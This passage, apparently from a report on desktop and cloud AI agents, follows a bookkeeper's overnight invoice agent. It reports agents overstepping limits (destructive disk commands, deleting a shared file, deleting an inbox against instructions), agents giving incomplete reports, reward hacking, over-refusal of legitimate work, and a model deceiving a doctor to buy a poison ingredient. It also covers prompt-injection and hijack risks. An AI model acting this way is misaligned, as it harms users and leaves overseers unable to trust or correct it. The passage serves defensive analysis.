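Some of these failures have causes other than timing. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had the relevant information and went ahead anyway. They use the term "blind goal-directedness" for an agent's tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context.

The researchers wrote 90 tasks for a Linux desktop in a virtual machine, 30 for each of three patterns, and gave them to nine models. Each agent received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, except for one model that can't read images, and had up to 15 steps. One of the models, o4-mini, also served as the judge. It read each agent's reasoning and actions, including its own, and judged whether the agent had set out to do something undesirable and whether it had carried it through.

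| Pattern | One of the tasks | Set out to do it | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Post the text of a file as a comment, when the file contains a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the request is unclear | Run "the script" that tidies a folder, when there are two and one deletes everything | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk used as extra memory | 87.4% | 28.9% |

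Across all the tasks, the agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of cases and finished it in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 most often (95.5%). A small Llama model finished it in only 17.7% of cases but set out to do it in 88.8%, so it mostly lacked the skill to cause the damage.

Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably brought out the behaviour, so these percentages show how agents respond to such tasks, not how often similar situations arise in ordinary office work. The judge was also slightly too strict. It agreed with human reviewers on 93.75% of labels in a sample of 48 runs, all from a single model, but about one in eleven of the runs it flagged for bad intentions seemed acceptable to the reviewers.

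Some of the failures aren't strictly overreach. An agent that posts the threat has done exactly what the user asked. The impossible partition is a better example of overreach. The user had asked for more swap space and had said nothing about rewriting the disk's partition table. When the agents couldn't create the partition through the ordinary settings window, some of them used powerful disk commands, which in some runs left the virtual machine unable to start. In the tasks with missing details, agents made up email addresses and the amounts of money transfers.

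Shayegani and colleagues found that some agents' written reasoning considered only how to do a task, not whether to do it. Other agents justified a harmful step by saying the user had requested it. Still others acted against their own reasoning, even without a delay between check and click. For example, an invoice agent could write that a bill looks like a duplicate and then enter it anyway. Telling the agents to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before each action, reduced the problem, but a substantial part remained.

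### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The models in that experiment are more than a year old, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In simulated cybersecurity tests, however, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

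Both results can be true, because the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and a model in a hacking exercise has already been asked to break into something. A model working on an accounting site has not. Still, the difference means that a model that scores well on staying within scope in one kind of work may not do so in another.

On September 28, the day before it presented dots, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the details to the Wall Street Journal. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model could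 complete more difficult tasks from start to finish without help, but was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It went ahead without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) also reports that the model went beyond the original request without checking back.

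When an agent works overnight, an unintended action can do more harm if the agent's summary omits it. Suppose the agent pays a bill that a bookkeeper only asked it to enter. If the summary includes the payment, she can call the bank at nine the next morning. Otherwise, she may not find it until she reconciles the bank account at the end of the month.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, hasn't removed this concern. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the model behaves much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests of agent work but is more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports what it did. For example, it might not mention an invoice it couldn't read. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card, is more pessimistic than OpenAI and considers GPT-6 Astra poorly aligned. Mowshowitz also expects such tests to become more misleading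 as models improve, so a newer model with the same score as an older one would behave worse. OpenAI's observation that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested gives that worry some support.

### What a cheating rate measures

The most recent comparison between companies' models comes from Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched at the start of December. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which the company describes as how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

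GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan uses the broader term "cheating", which covers tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file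 that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

An agent can satisfy an accounts office's checks dishonestly, even though the office has no scoring system to tamper with. If the site requires a due date and the invoice has none, the agent can make one up. If the bank reconciliation is out by £3, it can post £3 to "miscellaneous" to make the totals balance. If it is supposed to leave no unread mail, it can mark an illegible invoice as read. The file deletion could also happen in any shared folder. The benchmark is therefore relevant to office work, especially where it tests whether agents respect boundaries.

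It is much less useful for predicting how often something will go wrong with the invoices. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the agent cheats very rarely in all of them, or that it cheats a fifth of the time in one and never in the others. If the invoice work resembles that one scenario, the agent may cheat far more often than 0.8% of the time. Detection is also imperfect. Efroni notes that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own review of cheating in agent tests may have missed some cases.

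A low rate is still a good reason to prefer one model to another, particularly when the gap is as wide as 0.8% versus 62.8%. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. InternetUA cites some supporting research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

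Users' complaints suggest that reward hacking, a form of cheating, is a fairly small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. It classes 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions, and only 6.0% as reward hacking. It rates the damage in about one in five as costly to repair or worse. Nobody has verified these reports, an AI model sorted them, and they come largely from sites where programmers post, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. But they suggest that a bookkeeper should worry more about an agent that does too much than about one that cheats.

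### A deleted inbox

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, includes only cases in which an agent clearly and deliberately acted against its user's intention. It lists 44 so far, 25 of which involved both overreach and some form of deception. It excludes accidents in which the agent lost track of an instruction, although these damage the user's data just as much.

Summer Yue, who directed alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such an accident on X in February 2026. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers. After it had worked well for some time on a small test mailbox, Yue connected it to a real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until Yue approved. The agent started deleting messages. Yue ordered it to stop from a phone, but this had no effect, and Yue had to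 run to the agent's Mac mini to stop it.

Yue said this happened because the real inbox was too large. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software condenses the earlier part of the conversation into a summary, a process called compaction. In Yue's case the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval, and the agent continued with the rest of the job. Yue's posts are the main evidence for what happened, but Yue published screenshots of the exchange and had little to gain from an embarrassing story.

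The small mailbox had been a fair test of whether the agent could sort email, but not of whether it would remember a condition through hours of work. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for very long tasks, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. OpenAI explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

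The bookkeeper could repeat Yue's mistake by testing the routine on three invoices and then giving it a year's backlog, with the instruction "don't pay anything until I've looked" typed at the start. That instruction is only text in the model's input, so compaction can remove it. If that happened, a connector without a payment function would still prevent the payments. Yue also saw the deletions as they happened and could reach the computer, but the bookkeeper will be asleep and her agent's computer is in a data centre.

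## What changes when the agent runs on a cloud machine

Moving the agent to a data centre puts it out of the bookkeeper's reach, but also takes it off her laptop, which holds payroll files, private messages and a dozen logged-in sessions that the invoice work doesn't need. Engineers call this separation isolation, meaning that a program can reach outside its own environment only through openings that somebody has made on purpose.

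The usual tool for isolating an agent is a virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software. It has its own operating system, disk and memory, but runs on a real computer called the host. A program inside the virtual machine can normally list only the virtual machine's files. To read the host's files, it would need a shared folder or a flaw in the software that separates the two. Such flaws are rare and valuable, so a fraudster with a fake invoice is unlikely to have one.

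OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and sessions. It doesn't use the tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or sign-ins from the browser on the user's device. Dots work in this browser too. If a malicious invoice hijacks the agent, the agent can't open the bank tab or payroll file on the bookkeeper's laptop, because neither is on the machine where it runs.

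The virtual machine's isolation doesn't extend to websites. OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among the cloud browser's uses, and the agent can do these only after someone has signed the browser in to the accounting site. From then on, if the agent clicks "Submit payment", money leaves the account just as it would if the user had clicked the button at their own desk, even when the virtual machine is working perfectly.

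A bank's own site is somewhat better protected, because banks usually end a session after a few idle minutes. A session she opened at six would have expired by two. Accounting sites often keep users signed in for days, and many of these sites can be used to send payments.

### Kept machines and fresh ones

Some cloud machines start clean for every task. Windows 365 for Agents, a Microsoft service that provides Windows computers in the cloud for agents, became generally available on June 1, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents*. Microsoft says an agent checks a computer out of a pool for each task and then returns it, and that the service resets the sessions between uses. If a malicious download infects the machine during one task, the infection doesn't carry over to the next.

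OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in to websites between tasks, so the bookkeeper doesn't have to sign in every evening. But a hijacked agent would also be signed in to the accounting site.

Even a full reset cleans only the computer. If the agent entered the wrong bank details for a supplier on an accounting site, they remain there after the reset. A planted memory also survives if the provider stores the agent's memory outside that computer and loads it into each new run.

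### The same job in three places

Suppose the agent is allowed to use the mailbox and the whole accounting site, including payments. It can run in the bookkeeper's account on her laptop, in a virtual machine on the laptop, or on a cloud machine with no link to it. The failure could be in the agent, the laptop or the provider.

A hijacked agent that runs in the user's own account with full screen control can use every logged-in session in her browser and open her files. A thief who takes the laptop while it is unlocked can do the same, and may also find what the agent has stored. OpenAI's Computer History, for example, takes no screenshots, but it saves its memories of her work as plain-text files that stay on the Mac until she deletes them, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the laptop is locked and its disk encrypted, the thief probably gets only the hardware. An intruder in the provider's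 systems could read any screen captures and conversations the provider has kept.

Claude Cowork is the best-documented example of a virtual machine on a laptop, because Pluto Security examined its design in detail. Three barriers control what the virtual machine can send out. One stops programs inside it from opening a network connection directly, and Pluto confirmed that ordinary attempts to contact a website failed. Another forces permitted traffic through a relay on the Mac, and a third rejects addresses that aren't on an approved list. The disk the agent works on is new each time the machine starts. Inside the virtual machine, though, the main service runs with full administrator rights and there are no firewall rules, so a hijacked agent that takes over that service controls the entire virtual machine, and security then depends on the barriers around it.

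Those barriers would protect the bookkeeper well if the job involved only files. She could save the invoices in one approved folder, have the agent turn them into a spreadsheet, and import it into the accounting site herself. A hijacked agent could put false figures in the spreadsheet but couldn't open her mail. But when the agent enters the bills on the website itself, the virtual machine gives her almost no protection, because Cowork browses in her own Chrome.

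A virtual machine on the user's laptop gives little protection if the laptop is stolen, because the thief gets the virtual machine too. Pluto found that Cowork's logs contained the user's messages and complete records of the agent's actions, in files that any program on the Mac could read. Some of these records remained after the user deleted the session.

On the cloud machine, a hijacked agent can reach the mailbox and the accounting site but nothing else of hers. The laptop no longer holds the agent's cookies, but it probably has ChatGPT open. A thief with the unlocked laptop could ask the agent to pay an invoice, or request OpenAI's link for taking over the cloud browser by hand. An attacker who used malware to take control of her ChatGPT account could do the same from anywhere.

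An intruder at the provider could do much more in this arrangement, because the provider's machines hold sign-in cookies for a large number of customers. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie left behind after sign-in is enough to enter an account without the password or the second factor. Some websites reject a cookie that turns up on an unfamiliar computer, but many don't.

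| Where the agent runs | What a hijacked agent could reach | What a thief with the unlocked laptop could reach | What an intruder at the provider could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own account on the laptop | Every live session in her browser, her files and her other programs | The same, plus what the agent has stored there | Captures, conversations and memories that the provider keeps |
| Virtual machine on the laptop, with control of her Chrome | Approved folders and every live session in Chrome | Everything on the laptop, including the agent's logs | The same kind of records, and possibly the channel that sends tasks to the laptop |
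| Cloud machine with no link to the laptop | The mailbox, the accounting site and files on the cloud machine | Everything on the laptop, and the agent through her ChatGPT account | The same kind of records, plus live sessions for the mailbox and the accounting site |

The "channel" in the second row is Dispatch, a feature that lets a user send tasks from a phone to Cowork on the desktop. The messages travel through Anthropic's servers. Pluto also saw Anthropic turn on computer use for Pluto's test account from those servers, without updating the app. An intruder who controlled the servers might therefore be able to send tasks to customers' laptops. Pluto didn't test this, and requests for folder access would presumably still appear.

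### How the agent signs in

A cloud agent starts without any of the bookkeeper's sessions. Until August, OpenAI's instructions ruled out signing in at all. The cloud browser would not accept passwords or use a password manager, as Notebookcheck recalls. On August 25 OpenAI added a sign-in form, which works like this:

1. The agent reaches the accounting site's login page and stops.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and the address that will receive the password, for signs of phishing.
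3. The bookkeeper sees the address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. She types her password and any security code. They go straight to the remote browser, without passing through the model, and OpenAI doesn't store them.
5. The agent continues in the signed-in session, and can return to it on later nights until it expires.

Since December 2, dots have also been able to use saved logins. Xcelcor reports that these can come from a connected 1Password vault, ChatGPT's own password manager or the password manager on the user's phone. The user approves the login, and it works only on "supported websites", which OpenAI hasn't listed.

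An agent that never receives the password can't be tricked into emailing it or trying it on other sites, and it can't sign in again by itself when the session ends. However, hiding the password doesn't limit what the agent does during the session. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT agent can share files and change account settings on websites where it is signed in. On an accounting site, those settings may include the list of users, so a hijacked agent might add an account for the attacker that would remain after the agent's session expired.

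How long a session lasts matters more than how she signs in. If the accounting site keeps users signed in for two weeks, she approves about 26 sign-ins a year. If the site ends every session after eight hours, an approval at 5 p.m. expires at 1 a.m., an hour before the agent starts work. The cloud browser then pauses until she approves another sign-in, and the invoices have not been entered by morning.

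Microsoft removes that interruption by storing the credentials. Its *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation at scale* gives the example of an agent that logs in every night to a supplier's web portal and a desktop accounting system. The passwords stay either encrypted in Microsoft's Power Platform or in Azure Key Vault, a service for storing secrets. Only authorised agents can use them, and the model never receives them.

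A stored login suits overnight work better, but it lets the agent sign in without anyone approving it each time. It also makes short sessions less useful as a safeguard, because the agent can start a new session when the old one expires. Several agents can share the same login, so if one of them changes a supplier's details, the accounting site may record only the shared name and not which agent made the change.

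Giving the agent its own login on the accounting site, without the right to make payments, is still the safer choice. Microsoft already gives agents separate identities on its own systems, so every action there can be traced to a particular agent. OpenAI also lists agent identity among the measures it uses to run persistent agents internally. But neither company can make an outside accounting site offer logins with such narrow rights. If every login on the site can make payments, the agent can make them too, however well Microsoft manages its identity.

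OpenAI says its own limits require a user to take over to transfer money or change a password, and that a dot is designed to ask before making a payment. Paying a supplier from within the accounting site could fall under either rule. Either way, the dot has to wait, so it can prepare the night's payments but shouldn't send them before the bookkeeper arrives. These limits depend on OpenAI's software recognising a payment, which is harder on an unfamiliar site with a button labelled "Approve batch".

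The cloud browser also has a list of permitted websites, which the Mac's settings lack. By default it asks before opening any new site, and the bookkeeper can allow or block individual ones. If she allows only her webmail and the accounting site, the agent stops when a planted link leads anywhere else. That closes one route for stolen data, although data could still leave by email if the agent can send messages. Another setting allows every site, but OpenAI advises against it. She may be tempted to use it if the night's work keeps getting stuck on a supplier's download page.

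### When the cloud agent can reach back to the laptop

The cloud agent will probably need something on the user's laptop eventually. For example, a supplier list may exist only in a spreadsheet there. Some websites also block the cloud browser but work in the user's own, and OpenAI lets websites decide whether to block it.

The makers already offer such links. OpenAI lets dots work on their owner's laptop, and its Remote feature lets users start tasks on their computer from a phone. According to OpenAI, users turn Remote on through a setting called "Control this Mac or PC", and tasks can then use the computer's local files, desktop apps and browser. If a task uses Chrome through OpenAI's extension, it can also use sessions that are already signed in.

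A link like this undoes much of the isolation, because an instruction in a stranger's invoice that the agent reads in the data centre can now cause a click on the laptop. The link adds little risk overnight, while the laptop is off. But if a hostile invoice read on Monday night leaves an instruction in the agent's memory, the agent may act on it when the bookkeeper opens the laptop at nine the next morning.

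*Giving a Cloud Agent Hands on Your Machine* describes how Brightwave, a company that sells research agents, tried to build a safer link between a cloud agent and a user's laptop. The design assumes that an attacker may already control the model, so a separate program on the laptop, called a broker, checks every request against a list of permissions. The broker contains no model and makes no decisions of its own.

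Suppose the bookkeeper wants the agent to save its morning summary in a folder called Invoices. She picks the folder in an ordinary system window, and the broker records her choice. The agent can now read the folder and add new files, but it can't overwrite existing ones. If a hijacked agent requests the Payroll folder, the broker denies access, however persuasive the request. Permissions come only from her own clicks, through a separate channel the agent can't access. The agent needs another permission to run a command, which then runs without network access. If the broker can't set up those restrictions, the command doesn't run.

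The separate channel is the best part of the design. An agent that can click anywhere on the screen might be able to click "Allow" on its own request, so a permission window it can reach offers little protection. Brightwave's server must also record an approval before a risky action can go ahead, so tampering with the laptop app isn't enough to bypass this check.

These claims come from the company selling the product. The design is also more convincing for files than for programs. One of the permissions lets the agent operate a single application, and if that application is a browser, the agent again has access to all the bookkeeper's sessions. She would do better to copy the supplier spreadsheet to the cloud machine, where the agent can damage only the copy.

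### How to stop the agent

Closing a laptop stops an agent that runs on it, but an agent in the cloud keeps working even if the user closes the laptop and switches off the phone. OpenAI and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* both present this as a convenience. To stop the agent, the bookkeeper therefore needs to know what each of several other controls does.

Pausing is the quickest way to stop the dot. She opens its profile, selects the three-dot menu and chooses Pause. This is a control in the app rather than a message to the agent, which matters because Yue's typed orders to stop had no effect on OpenClaw. But pausing doesn't reverse a payment that the accounting site has already accepted. Sign-ins and connected apps have their own settings, so she should assume that a paused dot stays signed in and connected. She would also have to stop ChatGPT agent's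 scheduled tasks separately, on their own page.

To end the agent's signed-in sessions, the user opens the cloud browser's settings and clears the cookies for one site or all of them. The agent then has to sign in again. If the user has connected a password manager, it can ask the user to approve the new sign-in. If the agent uses Microsoft's stored credentials, it can sign in again without asking anyone, so the user also has to remove the credential or change the password to keep it out.

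Clearing the agent's cookies is enough if a user only wants the agent to stop, but not if someone may have copied them. Deleting a cookie normally removes one copy, and the website may keep accepting another until the session expires. Many sites have a button that logs out every device, which ends the agent's session along with the user's own, so Notebookcheck goes too far in saying that users can't sign the agent out from the website. Users should use that button after a breach at the provider.

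OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot also works across the apps its owner connects. A connected mailbox doesn't depend on the browser's cookies, so the agent may still be able to read its owner's mail after she has signed it out of every website. She has to disconnect the mailbox, 1Password and any link to the laptop one by one. Disconnecting 1Password prevents new sign-ins with the logins stored there but leaves existing sessions open. Xcelcor found no instructions for removing a login from ChatGPT's own password manager.

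Memory is the hardest to clear. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and adds to it as it learns how the user works. ChatGPT users can delete a saved memory, but OpenAI says they can't currently view, change or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off Memory stops ChatGPT and the dot from sharing new memories, but the dot keeps those it already has. If a malicious invoice has planted a false preference, the bookkeeper can't look for it and may have to delete the whole dot and teach a new one.

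| What she does | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the laptop | Work on the laptop | Everything in the cloud |
| Pauses the dot | Further work by the dot | Sessions, connected apps, saved logins and memories |
| Clears the cloud browser's cookies | Use of those sites without a new sign-in | Connected apps, saved logins, memories and any stolen copy of a cookie |
| Disconnects the apps and 1Password | Access through those apps, and new sign-ins from 1Password | Sessions that are already open, and memories |
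| Turns off ChatGPT's Memory | Sharing of memories between ChatGPT and the dot | The dot's existing memories, sessions and connections |

If she finds a payment one morning that she doesn't recognise, she should pause the dot and then call the bank. After that she can log out every device on the accounting site and disconnect the mailbox. She should also check the site for new users and changed bank details, because none of the agent's own controls would undo those. She can wait to delete the dot, since she may need its record of the night to find out what happened.

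### Whether the cloud is safer than the laptop

Running the agent on a separate cloud machine keeps it away from the user's files and sessions, as long as that machine has no link back to the user's computer. This is a large improvement over an agent that controls the user's whole desktop.

It also assumes that the worst damage would happen on the laptop. That is probably true for a photographer whose agent sorts twenty years of pictures. For the bookkeeper, the money and the supplier records are on a website, where the agent has the same powers whether it runs on the laptop or on a cloud machine. Moving the agent to the cloud therefore protects the payroll file but not the £1,240.

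A cloud provider such as OpenAI has a security staff and very likely protects its computers better than a user protects her laptop. But if she still signs in to her accounting site on the laptop every day, there are now two sets of sessions to steal instead of one. The sessions in the cloud also attract much more capable attackers, because a single break-in there could open thousands of companies' accounts.

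Finally, the user has to be able to stop a cloud agent at least as easily as one on her laptop. During the day, the agent on the laptop is clearly easier to stop, because she can see the pointer move and take the mouse. At night, an agent working on a locked Mac in an empty office is no easier to interrupt than one in a data centre. She can pause a dot from the phone beside her bed, but only if something wakes her.

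The cloud is better for an agent that would otherwise have access to everything on her desktop, but it makes little difference if the agent's only dangerous power is to pay suppliers. In that case, a login that can't make payments would protect her more than the choice of computer. If the accounting site doesn't offer one, she can let the agent enter the bills overnight and make the payments herself at nine.

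## How people can misuse the agent

If the bookkeeper makes the payments herself at nine, she has a chance to catch a forged invoice or a misread figure before any money moves. This protects the company only if she is honest and nobody else can give the agent orders or read what it has stored.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an agent to harm someone or gain at their expense, whereas in overreach the user is honest and the agent goes too far. *SEAM* (2026), a test of whether agents notice hazards that appear only when they combine facts from two screens, sorts earlier tests along similar lines. Some tests give the agent harmful instructions, some plant instructions in what it reads, and some give it innocent instructions that turn out to do harm. OS-Harm, a 2025 test of desktop agents, covers all three.

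A prompt injection also comes from a malicious person, but that person only needs to get the agent to read some text. The people listed in this table can command the agent, read its records or decide how it works.

| Who misuses the agent | How they have access | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The user | It is their own agent | The bookkeeper has it demand payment for work the company never did |
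| An employer or partner | A shared device, a known password or administrator rights | Someone reads what the agent recorded of her day |
| An intruder | A stolen login or tampered software | A stranger has it pay a false supplier |
| The provider | It builds and runs the agent | The agent favours a payment service that pays its maker a fee |

### A user who gives harmful orders

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate a phone through its screen. The tests used real phones and 27 commercial apps. They based 144 tasks on violations that Chinese authorities and news media had publicized, then expanded them into 1,381 variations. Harassment and abuse made up 38.1% of the original tasks. The rest included fraud, false information, manipulated reviews and purchases of controlled goods.

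The researchers gave the models each variation as a single request to see whether the models would refuse at the outset. They then tested five agents on 50 of the tasks, using a physical phone. A person approved each step except the final harmful one, such as the tap that would post an insult, which they blocked.

| Model | Refused at the outset (1,381 requests) | Refused on the phone (50 tasks) | Completed on the phone |
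|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |

GPT-5.4 refused most of these tasks, which shows that the makers of the other agents could have done better. It refused twice as often while operating the phone as it did before starting, which suggests that a harmful purpose may become clearer during the work.

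The averages need careful interpretation because the study counts a task as misuse if its outcome breaks a Chinese regulation. About 12% of the original tasks come under "social polarization", which includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. In many countries, a model that posted such things would be helping with ordinary speech.

The fraud results don't depend on that definition, and they are worse. Gemini refused 7.2% of harassment requests at the outset but only 1.4% of fraud requests, and Seed refused 11.5% and 2.8%, respectively. Scams are harder to recognize than insults because their wording can be ordinary. A demand for payment of a false debt, for example, looks just like the reminders a bookkeeper sends every week.

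Some agents could recognise harmful instructions when asked directly. GUI-Owl judged 68.8% of the misuse instructions harmful when Sun and colleagues asked about them, yet it carried out almost all of them when they were given as tasks. In a separate run on a real phone, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, deceived an online doctor into prescribing a medicine that is an ingredient of a poison, and paid for it.

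Gemini averaged 320 seconds and about 21 cents a task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. But it can run unattended, so it could work through about 90 tasks in an eight-hour night for about $19. GUI-Owl, which runs on a single consumer graphics card, needed 58 seconds a task, so it could work through nearly 500 a night.

Other tasks are harmful only when repeated. Someone who posts ninety bad reviews of a competitor is defrauding the site's readers, although a single review would just be an opinion. A model that evaluates each review separately may not find any that it should refuse.

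Criminals already use AI for large-scale attacks, though in the best-documented case AI helped with planning and programming rather than controlling a screen. Krebs on Security (2026) reports Amazon's account of a Russian-speaking hacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. When a target was well defended, the hacker moved on to an easier one.

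Newer models have since replaced those in the phone study, but there is little sign that they refuse harmful requests more often. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, such as "The director has approved this". Opus 5.5, also released in September, had a low refusal rate.

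The extra safeguards on the newest general model, Claude Fable 5.2, cover cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A false payment demand falls under neither, so stopping one depends on the model's ordinary training.

Stricter agents can also refuse legitimate work. In Anthropic's coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. The same trade-off would be awkward in accounts work, where a genuine final demand and a false one may have identical wording. An agent would learn more from checking the company's ledger, which should show whether the customer ever ordered anything.

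### An employer or partner who reads the records

The bookkeeper's employer has good reason to read the record of what the agent did overnight, which shows only the agent's work, because the agent handles the company's money. But the agent learned the job from a daytime record of the bookkeeper's own work.

Employers have long been able to buy software that takes periodic screenshots, logs keystrokes and measures time spent in each program. Its main limitation is that somebody has to review the results or trust a crude score. A score based on mouse movement would count the bookkeeper's four-minute call to a supplier as idle time, although that call is her best protection against fraud.

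A searchable screen history makes monitoring employees much less work. A manager who would never look through thousands of screenshots a day could ask an agent how often an employee had looked at job advertisements since the summer, and get an answer in seconds. The answer might be wrong, and the employee might never learn that anyone had asked.

When an employee teaches an agent to enter bills, the learned routine captures how she does the job, including the exceptions she explained aloud while recording. Ordinary monitoring software doesn't collect this. Her employer could use it to compare her with a colleague or to train her replacement. But she agreed to the recording to teach the agent, so using it to judge her changes both its purpose and its audience. Under Nissenbaum's test, this breaches her privacy even though the recording never leaves the company.

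Workplace monitoring can be legitimate, and its legality depends partly on notice and consent. Secrecy is a clearer sign of misuse than monitoring itself. An employer who administers an employee's Mac could probably read the plain-text memories that OpenAI's Computer History keeps there, without installing anything the employee might notice.

At home, a partner may be the one reading the agent's records. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to abuse, describes coercive control as a long-running effort to limit what a partner can do by watching them, isolating them and setting rules. Abusers increasingly do this through phones and online accounts.

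*Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) reviews research on how people spy on their partners, including through shared accounts, home router monitoring and hidden recording devices. One survey of online shops found more than 2,000 different devices suitable for spying on a partner, many of them advertised for that purpose. Abusers also often have access to the victim's phone and accounts.

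A partner who knows the password to a person's agent account can spy on them without installing stalkerware, which is software that someone secretly puts on another person's device to copy messages, location and other data. Installing stalkerware usually takes a few minutes alone with the device. It captures little of what happened before it was installed, and security software may flag it. The agent's history may go back months, and security software is unlikely to flag the agent because it is a familiar product that the victim chose.

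An abusive partner could also use the agent to answer an email in the victim's name or cancel an appointment, and a persistent agent could keep enforcing the partner's rules while the partner is at work. The research covers phones, accounts and household gadgets, so applying it to these agents is an inference. But the methods it describes rely on a shared device or a known password, which is also enough to open an agent's account.

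Some victims of partner violence ask AI systems for help. *Same violence, different answer* cites an expert review of four models, two of them built to help with partner violence, in which 60% of the answers on technology-facilitated abuse lacked critical safety warnings. One such warning is that a partner who can read the victim's account can also read the request for help. Changing the password may alert the partner, so it is safer to seek advice on a device and account the partner has never used.

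### An intruder who takes over the agent

Someone who steals the password to the bookkeeper's mailbox gets access to her mail. To use that access to steal money, the thief still has to find out which suppliers the company pays, when it pays them and what would make her suspicious, and then get into the accounting site.

Her agent's account contains signed-in sessions, memory, past conversations and a saved routine. An intruder can use the sessions to act on the sites where the agent is signed in, and can learn from the memory and conversations who the relevant people are. The routine describes how the company handles an invoice, perhaps including the amount below which nobody checks it. Together, these save the intruder most of the research that a convincing fraud requires. The intruder's actions also come from the machine that normally does this work, so they are harder to recognise as a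 break-in.

Krebs on Security reports that some users of OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, had left its control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found that a stranger could use the page to read every credential the agent used and download months of private messages and attachments. A quick search turned up hundreds of servers with exposed control pages.

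O'Reilly also pointed out that an intruder who controls the agent can change what its owner sees by filtering out messages or rewriting answers. The bookkeeper's morning summary might list 29 correct invoices and omit a thirtieth that the intruder added. To discover the extra one, she would have to compare the summary with the accounting site's own records.

Confirmation requests may not help either. OpenAI designs a dot to ask before it makes a payment, but if the request appears in the account the intruder has taken over, the intruder can approve it. A confirmation on a separate device, such as one in the bank's app on her phone, still works because the intruder doesn't have the phone. She should therefore protect the agent's account at least as carefully as the most valuable account it can reach.

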